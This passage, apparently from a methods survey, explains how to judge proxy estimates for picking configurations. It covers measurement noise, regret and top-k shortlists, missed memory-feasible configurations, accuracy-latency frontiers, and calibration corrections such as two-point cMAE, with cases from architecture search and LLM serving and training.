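This calculation assumes independent runs, but ten consecutive runs on one machine may share the same temperature, background work and network traffic, so they can all be slow together. If the developer measures one configuration in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in the machine's load will look like a difference between the configurations. It is better to work in rounds, running every configuration once in random order in each round, and to do some rounds on other days.

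The first runs after a start are often slower because the software is still loading data, compiling code or filling caches. Developers usually discard these warm-up runs, unless users will also face cold starts. The measured time also depends on when timing starts and stops. El Kady and colleagues started timing after loading the model and data, and stopped after the last batch of questions. At both points they made the program wait for the GPU to finish, since a program can otherwise continue while the GPU is still working. Across their half-size subsets, total running time had a standard deviation of about 1% to 3%, partly because the subsets contained different questions.

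Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the load in the test differs from the load in use. When El Kady and colleagues processed one BBQ-V question at a time, Qwen2.5 needed 72.7 minutes and Gemma 99.8. With larger batches, Qwen2.5 needed 55.9 minutes and Gemma only 32.3, a reversal far too large to be noise. A developer who expects both light and heavy traffic needs a separate target measurement, and a separate ρ, for each.

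### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can collect 8,000 answers in total, such as 20 configurations answering 400 questions each. Testing more configurations narrows the confidence interval but leaves fewer questions for each, which lowers the reliability, *R*. The table shows this trade-off for a proxy whose true Pearson correlation with noise-free accuracy is 0.9, when true accuracies lie near 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The margin is for a 95% interval after correction for attenuation and is approximately *1.96(1 − r²)/√((N − 3)R)*, where *r* is the observed correlation and *N* is the number of configurations.

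| Configurations | Questions each | Reliability | Expected observed correlation | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 0.94 | 0.87 | ±0.18 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.89 | 0.85 | ±0.14 |
| 40 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | ±0.13 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.73 | ±0.13 |
| 160 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | ±0.13 |

Going from 10 to 40 configurations narrows the margin considerably, but adding more barely narrows it further. The last two rows are also too favorable, because the formula treats reliability as known, and the correction depends more on reliability when reliability is low. About 40 configurations with 200 questions each is therefore a sensible choice here. If the true accuracies varied by only 1.5 points, keeping reliability at 0.80 would require 800 questions per configuration.

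Experiments with summarization scores also support adding configurations once the measurements are reasonably precise. In a 2022 study of ROUGE and similar automatic scores, Deutsch and colleagues calculated the scores on the whole test set instead of only on the texts that people had rated. This narrowed the confidence intervals by 12% to 14% when the bootstrap resampled both summarization programs and texts. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of configurations, which here are the programs, so adding about a third more programs would have had the same effect. The comparison is indirect because the extra texts made only the proxy more precise, not the human ratings.

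Within one configuration's share of the budget, new questions are more useful than repeated answers to old ones, because they reduce data noise as well as prediction noise, and repeats reduce only prediction noise. Repeats make sense once the developer has used every available question, or when preparing a new question costs much more than running an old one again. If each configuration takes a long time to set up, for instance because a large model has to load, it becomes better to test fewer configurations and measure each one more.

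For latency, a few pilot runs show how many repeats are necessary. If the standard deviation is three seconds between configurations and half a second between runs of the same configuration, one run of each gives a reliability of 0.97, and any additional runs should go to new configurations. If the standard deviation between configurations is also only half a second, one run of each gives a reliability of 0.5, and reaching 0.8 takes four independent runs of each.

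## Whether the best configurations are found

ρ and pairwise agreement describe the whole list of configurations, but a developer uses only the top of it. Usually the developer either deploys the proxy's first choice, or measures its first few choices and deploys the best of those. Several measures assess that choice directly.

### Measures of the choice

Suppose a proxy ranks *N* configurations and the developer takes its first *k* as a shortlist.

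| Measure | Definition | Expected value for a random shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* hit | Whether the shortlist contains the configuration with the best target measurement | *k/N* |
| Precision among the top *k* | Share of the shortlist that belongs to the true top *k* | *k/N* |
| Best true rank | Rank, by target measurement, of the best configuration on the shortlist | *(N + 1)/(k + 1)* |
| Regret | How much worse the best configuration on the shortlist is than the best available | Depends on the values |

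The survey *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) calls the best true rank N@K. Ning, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures*, divide it by the number of candidates, so that results from lists of different lengths are comparable. For running times, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LM-SimBench*, define regret as a percentage:

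*regret = 100 × (fastest time on the shortlist / fastest time of all − 1)*

For accuracy, regret is often a plain difference in points.

In the six-configuration example, the measured times are 8 seconds for L1, 11 for L3, 13 for L2, 22 for L4, 30 for L5 and 48 for L6. The first row below shows the original proxy, and the other rows show proxies with different errors.

| Order by proxy | ρ | True rank of first choice | Precision among top 2 | Regret, *k* = 1 | Regret, *k* = 2 |
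|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, L2, L3, L4, L5, L6 | 0.943 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| L3, L1, L2, L4, L5, L6 | 0.943 | 2 | 2/2 | 37.5% | 0 |
| L2, L1, L3, L4, L5, L6 | 0.829 | 3 | 1/2 | 62.5% | 0 |
| L1, L3, L2, L6, L5, L4 | 0.771 | 1 | 2/2 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping the two fastest configurations makes the developer's choice three seconds slower without changing ρ. The proxy in the last row has the lowest ρ but still leads to the best choice, because it misranks only slow configurations. Measuring the proxy's top two configurations instead of trusting its first choice removes the regret in every row.

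Ties need a rule here too. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026), which reports ρ, pairwise agreement and regret, averages the results of all candidates that tie for first place. This average is what a developer can expect from picking one of them at random. The coarse proxy that labels L1, L2 and L3 "fast" would give an average of 10.7 seconds, a regret of 33%.

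A top-1 hit is a yes-or-no result, so one success is weak evidence that a proxy is good. The sound-detection study compares its proxies over 174 separate selection tasks, enough to estimate average regret with a confidence interval, but most developers have only one or two such tasks.

Calculating regret also requires knowing the best configuration. If a developer has measured only 20 configurations out of a million, regret relative to the best of the 20 can be much lower than regret relative to the best of all. Reference noise, in contrast, makes regret look higher. Suppose two configurations are equally accurate and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. One will appear better by 1.7 points on average. Even a perfect proxy can only pick between them at random, so it will show an average regret of 0.85 points. Measuring the leading configurations again on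 new questions reduces this error.

### The highest ρ and none of the top 100

Neural architecture search, the automated design of a network's structure, suits these checks because researchers have already trained every candidate in some collections of designs. NAS-Bench-201, for example, lists the accuracy of 15,625 designs on the image-classification tasks CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The proxies are formulas that score a network before any training. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022) reports scores from 13 of them for these and other designs. Each score took an average of 2.6 seconds to calculate.

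Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, used those scores to test what a developer would find by training each proxy's 200 highest-ranked designs. On CIFAR-10, the highest ρ was 0.775, for nwot, a proxy that measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Another proxy, synflow, had a ρ of at most 0.73.

| How the 200 designs were chosen | True top 100 found, CIFAR-10 | Regret, CIFAR-10 | True top 100 found, CIFAR-100 | Regret, CIFAR-100 |
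|---|---|---|---|---|
| nwot | 0 | 0.91% | 7 | 1.50% |
| synflow | 22 | 0.00% | 36 | 0.03% |
| Combined ranks of all 13 proxies | 0 | 1.34% | 6 | 1.50% |
| At random (average) | 1.4 | 0.66% | 1.4 | 1.66% |

On CIFAR-10, a developer who picked the proxy nwot for its ρ would have done worse than one who picked 200 designs at random. The mistake is easy to make because Krishnakumar and colleagues found that nwot was one of the two proxies with the highest ρ across their benchmarks.

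If the scores and accuracies had a joint normal distribution with a ρ of 0.775, nwot's first 200 designs would include nearly half of the true top 100. They include none, which means nwot's errors are concentrated at the top of the list. ρ can still be high because the top 100 are only 0.6% of all designs, and it depends almost entirely on the rest.

Ning and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in another kind of proxy, which trains one large network containing all the candidates and scores each candidate with its share of the weights. In four of the five collections of designs they studied, these proxies were better at identifying the worst designs than the best. In one of these collections, they compared scoring candidates by accuracy with scoring them by loss, which also reflects how confident the network is in each answer. Using loss raised Kendall's τ from 0.38 to 0.51,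 equivalent to raising pairwise agreement from 0.69 to 0.76. Precision among the top 5% rose much more, from 14% to 31%.

The difference between nwot and synflow may come from which designs they favor. In the CIFAR-100 data, Krishnakumar and colleagues report that the number of active operations in a design correlates at 0.57 with synflow's scores, 0.28 with nwot's scores and 0.35 with accuracy itself. Synflow therefore favors large designs more than it should on average. That could help it find the very best designs if those are mostly large, but this is only a possible explanation.

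However, the practical loss from using nwot was small. Touayouch and colleagues calculate regret relative to the best design's CIFAR-10 accuracy of 91.57%, so a regret of 0.91% is about 0.8 percentage points. Many designs have nearly the same accuracy, so a shortlist can miss all of the top 100 and still contain a good one.

Their own search method, ZAPS, shows the same difference between the two measures. It trains designs in batches and uses the results of each to choose the next. After training 200 designs on CIFAR-10, it had found 52 of the true top 100 on average, while an older method called BANANAS had found 35. Yet the two methods' regrets were 0.05% and 0.06%, too close to distinguish, and both found the single best design in about 78% of runs. The additional top designs are useful to a developer who wants several good options, for example to compare their speed, but not to one who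 wants only the most accurate.

### A moderate ρ and the best configuration in the top three

Dong and colleagues tested proxies for the time one training step of a language model takes. Each configuration is a way of dividing the work among chips. Some also use recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed.

They first compared two simulators on six configurations of a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Calculon estimates times from formulas, and vTrain combines measured timings of small operations.

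| | Calculon | vTrain |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Average percentage error | 8.9% | 1.9% |
| Regret of first choice | 0 | 0 |
| True top three found | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Time per estimate | 1.8 ms | 25.5 ms |

The difference in ρ comes entirely from one swap of neighbouring configurations, as in the six-configuration example. Calculon found the fastest configuration and the correct top three, so the swap must be between second and third place or among the three slowest. It would not have affected a developer choosing the fastest configuration. But a random ranking of six configurations has a one-in-six chance of putting the fastest first, so the test is weak evidence that either simulator would choose well from a longer list.

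In the second comparison, Dong and colleagues timed the same configurations on eight Ascend 910B3 chips and eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, then checked how well the Ascend times predicted the best configuration for the V100s. The last two rows below give ρ values calculated from their published times for two groups of configurations, which differ in tensor parallelism (the number of chips that share each matrix operation).

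| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 15 | 11 |
| ρ, all configurations | 0.718 | 0.664 |
| Regret of first choice | 0 | 6.9% |
| Regret of best of three | 0 | 0 |
| ρ, each operation on one or two chips | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| ρ, each operation on four or eight chips | 0.94 | 0.83 |

For both models, the three fastest configurations on the Ascend chips included the fastest on the V100. A developer could therefore have found the fastest by measuring three configurations on the V100 instead of 15 or 11. Random shortlists of three would contain the best configuration both times with a probability of only 5%, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but two successes can't establish how often the method works. For the smaller model, the second-fastest configuration on the V100 was only 4.5% slower than the fastest but ranked seventh on the Ascend chips. If it had been the fastest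 by a small margin, the shortlist would have missed it, though the regret would have been small.

The separate ρ values show that most of the disagreement is a family error. The V100 system takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the Ascend system when one or two chips share each operation, but it is faster when eight chips do. Within each group, configurations rank in almost the same order on both systems.

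A developer who knows about such a family error can shortlist the best configuration from each family. Here, measuring only the configuration that ranked first on the Ascend system in each of the two groups would have found the two fastest V100 configurations for both models. This makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the groups were chosen by looking at the V100 times. Grouping by recomputation, as Dong and colleagues did, left ρ at about 0.7 in the three larger groups, but the fastest configuration was the same on both systems in all four groups.

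A shortlist helps only if the final choice relies on something better than the proxy that produced it. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether a second proxy could improve the choice of training settings for image classifiers that would later face an unfamiliar kind of image. The first proxy, accuracy on held-out images of familiar kinds, reduced 64 candidates to 16. The second tested each of the 16 on a familiar kind of image left out of its training and favored high, consistent results. Over 14 unfamiliar kinds of images from two collections, the two-step choice was better than the first proxy's top candidate in five cases and worse in nine. The average gain, with the collections weighted equally, was 0.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.7 to 1.0. The second proxy therefore gave no reliable improvement, even though its test resembled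 the real task more closely.

### Good configurations that the proxy discards

Before ranking configurations by speed, a developer usually removes those estimated not to fit in memory. If the estimate is wrong, the developer can remove good configurations, and a ranking score calculated on the rest won't show the mistake.

If a memory model wrongly rejects L1 in the six-configuration example and the proxy ranks the other five perfectly, ρ is 1 and the proxy's first choice, L3, is the fastest of the five. But L3's regret compared with all six is 37.5%.

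This happened on a larger scale in Dong and colleagues' test of Calculon. Twenty configurations of the 1.8-billion-parameter model fit in memory when they were run, but Calculon's memory model rejected seven of them. Among the 13 it accepted, ρ for running time was 0.753, and the configuration it ranked first was the fastest of the 13. The fastest of all 20 was quite possibly among the seven it rejected, because Calculon overestimated memory most for configurations without recomputation, by 13 to 29 GiB in several cases, and these usually train faster. In all nine pairs of configurations of the two Qwen3 models that differed only in whether they used recomputation, the one without it was faster on both types of chip.

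The comparison of the two simulators may have the same problem, because it includes only the six of the ten test configurations for which both simulators gave valid predictions.

Missing configurations also affect the comparison between chips. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, five configurations have complete results on the Ascend chips but not on the V100. Dong and colleagues don't know why these runs are incomplete, but lack of memory is a likely reason, because the V100 has 32 GiB, half as much as the Ascend chip, and none of the five configurations uses recomputation. The successful shortlist leaves out all five.

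A developer working only from the Ascend times would not know to do this. Recomputation added about 39% to Ascend running times for this model, so the five missing configurations would take roughly 4.0 to 6.3 seconds there. The configuration that is fastest on the V100 takes 6.4 seconds on the Ascend chips, so the missing ones would all rank ahead of it and probably fill the first three places. If they can't run on the V100, the developer would have to check memory first or go down the list to about seventh place.

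Even a nearly perfect ranking by memory doesn't prevent such errors, because whether a configuration fits depends on the amount of memory it uses. After calibration on measurements from the V100, Calculon ranked the configurations of the smaller Qwen3 model by peak memory with a ρ of 0.993, but its memory estimates for individual chips were off by 16% on average. The fastest configuration uses 29.0 GiB. A 16% overestimate would put it at 33.7 GiB, above the limit, and would also exclude two others that use 28.1 GiB. The fastest remaining configuration would be 4.5% slower.

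Developers notice when the memory model wrongly accepts a configuration, because the run fails, but they don't notice wrong rejections, because those configurations are never run. It is therefore worth trying a few promising configurations that the model predicts will slightly exceed the memory limit. Reports should give the share of feasible configurations that the model accepts, which was 65% for Calculon, and calculate regret against all feasible configurations. They should also give the share of accepted configurations that turn out not to fit. Calculon's test couldn't measure this, because all 20 configurations fit.

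### Recovering the frontier

A developer who wants a range of options instead of a single winner can check whether the proxy finds the frontier of accuracy and latency. This check requires measuring every configuration, which is possible only for a small set. Li and colleagues did it for two of FlowCompile's workflows.

For HotpotQA, they allowed three models and two token budgets, which gives six settings per component. They used the full workflow and a reduced version with one answer generator and a component that formats the answer. The total of 252 configurations matches 6³ for the full workflow plus 6² for the reduced one. For LiveCodeBench, they allowed two models and two budgets, and used the full workflow and a version with a single programmer, for a total of 80 configurations. They ran all of these configurations, plotted the measured accuracy and latency of each, and marked the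 ones on the estimated frontier.

On HotpotQA, they report that the estimated frontier matches the measured one. On LiveCodeBench, they say that the marked configurations are high-quality and range from fast to accurate, and that most of the others are worse than some alternative on both measures.

Unlike the samples of 20, these tests could reveal a good configuration that the proxy rated poorly. But they were easier than the real task because both used budgets of 10 and 10,000 tokens, which produce large gaps in latency. The full HotpotQA search has 16 budgets, many only 100 tokens apart. The tests also did not include MATH-500, where the accuracy estimates were weakest.

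Li and colleagues judge the match from plots and give no numerical score. A plot can reveal large errors in the proxy, but small differences are hard to see. In the full HotpotQA search, for example, the fast and the accurate configuration they single out differ by only 1.4 points. Most unmarked configurations are worse than some alternative, but this is not strong evidence that the proxy finds the best ones, because the same is true of most configurations in almost any large set. If accuracy and latency were unrelated, only about six of 252 configurations would be on the frontier. A trade-off between the two puts more configurations on the frontier, but even if there were 25, 90% of the set would be off it.

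Several numbers could replace the visual judgment. In the invented example below, the latency estimates are exact, and the only error is the proxy's underestimate of M3's accuracy.

| Configuration | Latency | Measured accuracy | Estimated accuracy | On true frontier | On estimated frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 s | 60% | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| M2 | 8 s | 72% | 72% | Yes | Yes |
| M3 | 12 s | 80% | 71% | Yes | No |
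| M4 | 14 s | 78% | 78% | No | Yes |
| M5 | 20 s | 84% | 84% | Yes | Yes |

The proxy finds three of the four points on the true frontier, and three of the four points on its own frontier are correct. Both shares are 75%, and they correspond to the two halves of Li and colleagues' frontier-consistency requirement.

Both shares treat all misses alike. If M4 took 12.1 seconds and reached 79.9%, it would be an almost perfect substitute for M3, but the shares would still be 75%. Hypervolume takes the size of the loss into account. With two measures, it is the area between the frontier and a reference point that is worse than every configuration. If the reference point is 24 seconds and 50% accuracy, the calculation adds up how far the best available accuracy exceeds 50% at each latency limit up to 24 seconds:

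- True frontier: 4 × 10 + 4 × 22 + 8 × 30 + 4 × 34 = 504
- Configurations the proxy selected, at their measured values: 4 × 10 + 6 × 22 + 6 × 28 + 4 × 34 = 476

The proxy loses 28/504, or 5.6%, of the hypervolume. With the near-perfect substitute, the loss would be 0.3%. These figures depend on the reference point. Moving it to 100 seconds reduces the proxy's loss to 0.9%, because both frontiers gain the same large area at the slow end. A report should therefore state the reference point, and the developer should choose it before seeing the results.

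A developer with a fixed latency limit needs to know the regret at that limit. With a limit of 13 seconds, the best of the proxy-selected configurations is M2, which is eight points less accurate than M3. With a limit of 15 seconds, M4 is available and the regret is two points. With a limit of 10 or 20 seconds, the regret is zero. The largest regret over all limits that matter is the worst case, which an average such as hypervolume can hide.

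Li and colleagues could also calculate regret with expected utility, their measure that combines accuracy with a latency score according to a preference weight. On a scale of 0 to 100, FlowCompile averages 85.5 over the four benchmarks, and the best alternative method averages 76.5. These averages show that FlowCompile chooses better configurations than the other methods, but not how close its choices are to the best available. For the sets of 252 and 80 configurations that they measured completely, the best possible utility at each preference weight is known, so they could calculate how far FlowCompile's choices fall below it.

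With a million configurations, a developer can test only a sample of those outside the estimated frontier. If 60 randomly chosen configurations include none that improves on the selected ones, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the configurations outside the frontier would do so, but that could still be almost 50,000 configurations. A more useful sample would draw from configurations that the proxy places just behind the frontier, where a small error is enough to exclude a good one, and would include some from each family in case the proxy underestimates a whole family.

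## Calibration and the error left after bias is removed

A developer with a latency limit needs estimates that are close to the real values as well as in the right order. Closeness is usually measured by mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and measurement. In the six-configuration example, the estimates are 4, 7, 2, 9, 10 and 18 seconds too low, so the mean absolute error is 8.33 seconds, which is longer than the 8 seconds the fastest configuration takes. A developer who looked only at this error would discard the proxy, even though it identifies the fastest configuration and reverses just one pair.

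Most of the error follows a pattern, because every estimate is too low and the shortfall tends to grow with latency. Calibration uses real measurements to remove such patterns. The error that remains shows how well the proxy tracks the differences between configurations.

The scores in *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test of engineering calculations for hypersonic vehicles, are similarly biased but rank models well. A language model grades the answers, and a comparison with human grades on 62 items suggests that the overall scores may be off by three to five points. Yet the two sets of grades ranked six models in nearly the same order (ρ = 0.94), with only one adjacent pair swapped.

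### Offset, affine and isotonic corrections

The simplest correction adds the same constant to every estimate. An affine correction also multiplies the estimate by a constant, which corrects a wrong scale. An isotonic correction can follow any curve that never falls as the estimate rises. To fit one, a program sorts the measurements by estimate and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order. In the example, L2 and L3 took 13 and 11 seconds, so both get 12, and the other four configurations keep their measured values.

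The table shows the results of applying all three corrections to the example. The offset and the affine fit use least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors. The last column comes from leaving out one configuration at a time, fitting the correction to the other five and predicting the missing one.

| Correction | Fewest measurements | Average error on the six fitted configurations | Average error on the configuration left out |
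|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.33 s | 8.33 s |
| Constant offset | 1 | 4.00 s | 4.80 s |
| Affine | 2 | 1.84 s | 2.90 s |
| Isotonic | Several across the whole range | 0.33 s | 6.30 s |

The isotonic correction looks almost perfect on the fitted configurations because it mostly repeats their measurements. On held-out configurations, it is worse than a constant offset. Much of that error comes from L6, since an isotonic fit has no slope to continue past its last point. When L6 is left out of the fit, the correction can't predict more than 30 seconds, but L6 takes 48.

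The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, advises against isotonic calibration with far fewer than 1,000 samples because it tends to overfit. That advice concerns classifiers, where each sample only shows whether a prediction was right. A measured latency contains more information, so a developer may need fewer samples, but 20 configurations are still very few for fitting a free-form curve. Even with 400 labelled answers, a linear correction gave the best overall ranking of models in *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which corrects scores for individual answers.

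An affine correction can remove much of a proxy's error when the proxy already follows the measured trend. *BASTION* (Oh, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long a large model takes to check words proposed by a smaller one. Its formula, based on the hardware's computing and memory speed, followed the trend but underestimated the times. A linear calibration for each pairing of GPU and model cut the root-mean-square error from 30.6 to 3.1 milliseconds for one model and from 26.4 to 3.5 for another. Replacing this calibration with a single scale factor, updated during use, made text generation slightly faster for two of three models but about 13% slower for the third.

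### FlowCompile's two-point calibration

Li and colleagues fit their affine correction to just two configurations, the ones with the lowest and highest estimates. These two anchors determine a straight line:

*calibrated estimate = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × (x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)*

Here *x* is the estimate to correct, *x₁* and *x₂* are the lowest and highest estimates, and *y₁* and *y₂* are the measurements of the same two configurations. The calibrated mean absolute error (cMAE) is the average absolute error after this correction, including the anchors.

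In the example, the anchors are L1 and L6. Their estimates differ by 26 seconds and their measurements by 40, so each estimated second corresponds to 40/26, or about 1.54, measured seconds.

| Configuration | Estimate | Calibrated estimate | Measurement | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (anchor) | 4 s | 8.0 s | 8 s | 0 s |
| L2 | 6 s | 11.1 s | 13 s | 1.9 s |
| L3 | 9 s | 15.7 s | 11 s | 4.7 s |
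| L4 | 13 s | 21.8 s | 22 s | 0.2 s |
| L5 | 20 s | 32.6 s | 30 s | 2.6 s |
| L6 (anchor) | 30 s | 48.0 s | 48 s | 0 s |

The correction reduces the average error from 8.33 to 1.56 seconds, or to 2.35 seconds over the four configurations that are not anchors. ρ remains 0.943 because the correction leaves L2 ahead of L3.

For FlowCompile, Li and colleagues report an average cMAE of 4.4 seconds for latency and 2.3 percentage points for accuracy. The latency average depends heavily on MATH-500, where workflows run longest. The table compares each benchmark's error with the latency difference between the fast and accurate configurations the paper highlights.

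| Benchmark | Latency cMAE | Difference between the two configurations | cMAE as a share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.8 s | 77.4 s | 4% |
| MATH-500 | 10.8 s | 153.6 s | 7% |
| HotpotQA | 0.1 s | 4.0 s | 3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.8 s | 32.5 s | 12% |

LiveCodeBench has the largest error relative to this difference, although its error in seconds is below average. It also has the lowest ρ for latency.

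For accuracy, the cMAE was 1.5 points on GSM8K and 4.7 on MATH-500, which implies an average of about 1.5 for the other two benchmarks.

Li and colleagues chose two points because a regression would require measuring many workflows, while FlowCompile is meant to work with very few measurements. They acknowledge that a regression would be statistically more robust, but their choice suits a developer who can run only two workflows. The estimates alone determine the two anchors, so the developer knows which workflows to run before measuring anything. On an estimated frontier, the slowest configuration also has the highest estimated accuracy, so the same two runs can calibrate both latency and accuracy.

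Using the extremes also keeps the anchors far apart. A line through L1 and L3 would predict 23.6 seconds for L6, which takes 48. A line through L2 and L3 would have a negative slope, so the correction would reverse the ranking.

However, avoiding extra evaluations is a weaker reason for reporting only the two-point result in the paper's own test, because Li and colleagues had already measured all 20 configurations. They could also have reported the error of a regression, and the uncalibrated error to show how much bias the calibration removed.

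### Weaknesses of cMAE

The two anchors have zero error by construction, which lowers the average error. With 20 configurations the effect is small, and excluding the anchors would raise the published figures from 4.4 to about 4.9 seconds and from 2.3 to about 2.6 points. With six configurations, excluding them would raise the average error by half.

Noise in an anchor's measurement is a bigger problem because it affects almost every calibrated estimate. Suppose L6 takes 54 seconds instead of 48 because the machine is busy. The line becomes steeper, and cMAE rises from 1.56 to 2.59 seconds, even though the proxy and the other five measurements are unchanged. The two anchors still show no error. Repeating the anchor measurements is therefore more useful than repeating any others.

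Noise in the remaining measurements also adds to cMAE, so even a perfect proxy would not reach zero. If accuracies are near 90% and the noise is typical of configurations that answer the same questions, a perfect proxy would have a cMAE of about one point on MATH-500's 400 test questions and about half a point on GSM8K's roughly 1,055. The published errors of 4.7 and 1.5 points are well above these values, so sampling noise probably explains only a small part of them.

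A cMAE of a few points can also be large if the configurations barely differ. It can be compared with the error from giving every configuration the same value. If accuracies are spread evenly over a range, guessing the midpoint gives an average error of a quarter of that range. On MATH-500, the two configurations that Li and colleagues single out differ by ten points, so the average error over an even spread that wide would be 2.5 points, much less than the cMAE of 4.7. The 20 tested configurations may cover a wider range, but with an even spread it would have to be more than 18.8 points for the calibrated estimates to do better than a constant guess. The paper's description of the calibrated errors as low is therefore doubtful for this benchmark.

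The estimates may still be informative, as the ρ of 0.81 suggests, and a straight line may be the wrong correction. Suppose five configurations have estimated accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and measured accuracies of 60%, 80%, 88%, 92% and 94%. The proxy ranks them perfectly, but the measured values level off near the top. The line between the extremes puts the middle three at 68.5%, 77% and 85.5%, well below their measured values. cMAE is therefore 5.8 points, because it removes a constant offset and a wrong scale but still counts a nonlinear monotone distortion as error. An isotonic correction would remove this error if the developer had enough measurements to fit it.

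Calibrating on the same configurations used for evaluation also underestimates the error on new ones, as happened with the least-squares fits to the six configurations. Two-point calibration largely avoids this problem when there are 20 configurations, because 18 of them aren't used in the fit. But all 18 have estimates between the anchors and come from the same estimated frontier, so their errors don't measure how accurate the line is beyond the anchors or for configurations off that frontier.

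Dong and colleagues also measured errors on their calibration data. They adjusted the simulator Calculon separately for Nvidia and Ascend chips, using measurements of two models on each. Its estimates of training time for those same configurations were then off by 8% to 11% on average.

### Fitting on separate configurations

A better test is to fit the correction on one set of configurations and calculate its error on another. Using more calibration points also makes the fitted line more precise. If measurements scatter around the true line with standard deviation σ, a line fitted through two points has a standard error of σ at those points and 0.71σ midway between them. With ten evenly spaced points, the standard error falls to 0.59σ at the ends and 0.32σ in the middle.

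Wang, Chiang and Marculescu (2026), in *ACSeL*, used 30 separate configurations to calibrate estimates from AIConfigurator, the serving tool of Xu and colleagues. They worked with a workstation GPU and a small computer for edge devices, and fitted separate corrections for each serving program and each phase of generation. Each correction is a straight line between the logarithms of estimated and measured latency:

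*log(measured latency) = γ × log(estimate) + δ*

Taking logarithms makes the fit depend on proportional errors. Estimating half the measured time counts as the same error at 20 milliseconds as at 400, so the slowest configurations don't dominate the fit. Wang and colleagues also minimized absolute errors instead of squared ones, which limits the influence of a few unusual measurements.

They tested the result on almost 18,000 other latency measurements, covering five combinations of hardware and serving software. For the time to the first token, the median error averaged 113.0% before calibration and 30.6% after. Fitting the same correction by minimizing squared error left an average of 66.5%.

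Calibration was less successful for the time per later token, where the raw estimates were already fairly accurate. The absolute-error fit improved three of the five combinations but made two worse, raising their typical errors from 5.8% to 8.8% and from 17.7% to 19.7%. The squared-error fit was far worse, with typical errors between 77% and 633%. A developer should compare raw and calibrated estimates on separate configurations before adopting a correction.

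Calibrated estimates can also be risky near an absolute limit. Wang and colleagues used the estimates to search for configurations that meet given latency limits. The published percentages imply 25 requests for each type of hardware.

| Hardware and estimates | Requests for which the search proposed a configuration | Proposals that met the limits when measured |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, raw | 12 | 8 |
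| Workstation, calibrated | 23 | 12 |
| Edge device, raw | 4 | 4 |
| Edge device, calibrated | 19 | 10 |

With calibrated estimates, the search found more configurations that met the limits, but only about half of its proposals did so. This is roughly what one would expect if about half of the real latencies exceed their fitted estimates and the search favors configurations close to the limit. Most failures were small. When Wang and colleagues allowed latencies up to 10% over the limit, 21 of the 23 workstation proposals and 16 of the 19 edge-device proposals passed. A developer with a strict limit could add a safety margin based on errors measured on separate configurations.

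The choice of calibration points can matter a great deal when there are few of them. *VLALagBench* (2026) predicts how delays in a robot's control model affect its success at setting down objects, and calibrates the prediction with one complete measured curve and one point from each of two others. For one control model, the median error across such calibrations was 7.7 percentage points, and 80% of them had errors between 4.5 and 14.4 points. The calibration behind the paper's main predictions had an error of 4.2 points on 133 other measurements, so it seems to have been an unusually good one. Sampling noise in the measurements was 2.6 points. If that noise is independent of the prediction's own error, the prediction was off by about √(4.2² − 2.6²), or 3.3 points.

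Calibration points should also cover every way in which the configurations differ. Dong and colleagues tested this with the simulator vTrain, which is calibrated by supplying the operation timings it combines, rather than by fitting a line to its final estimates. With six calibration configurations at the extremes of tensor parallelism, vTrain's average error on eight fixed test configurations was 11.77%. With ten that also varied data and pipeline parallelism, it fell to 2.08%. The second set was both larger and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from variety alone. But more measurements of tensor parallelism could hardly have supplied the timings needed for data and pipeline parallelism.

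### Bias that differs between families

A single affine correction with a positive slope preserves the order of the estimates, so it can't put L3 ahead of L2. After calibration, the estimates are still 15.7 seconds for L3 and 11.1 seconds for L2. An isotonic correction can at best tie the two.

Changing the calibration can still change absolute scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) scores generated programs by comparing their running times with those of human solutions, after an affine correction for timing differences. Stricter constants in this correction lowered every model's score for producing very fast programs, but the models trained to write fast code stayed in the same order. A baseline model trained only for correctness lost proportionally more, so its relative gap to the others widened.

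Applying the same correction to all configurations can't remove a bias that differs between families of configurations. For example, a proxy might omit six seconds of communication for every configuration that uses several chips but otherwise be exact.

| Configuration | Measurement | Estimate | One affine correction for all | Separate offset for each family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (one chip) | 10 s | 10 s | 15 s | 10 s |
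| Q1 (several chips) | 14 s | 8 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| P2 (one chip) | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s | 20 s |
| Q2 (several chips) | 24 s | 18 s | 19 s | 24 s |

The proxy wrongly ranks Q1 ahead of P1 and Q2 ahead of P2, so ρ is 0.6. Two-point calibration lowers the average error only from 3 to 2.5 seconds and leaves the order unchanged. A separate offset for each family removes the error and corrects the order. Each offset needs only one accurate measurement, but noise in that measurement shifts the whole family relative to the others.

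To find such a bias, a developer can average the signed errors that remain within each family after calibration. Here the calibrated estimates are on average 2.5 seconds too high for one chip and 2.5 seconds too low for several chips. Absolute errors would not show this difference, because they average 2.5 seconds in both families.

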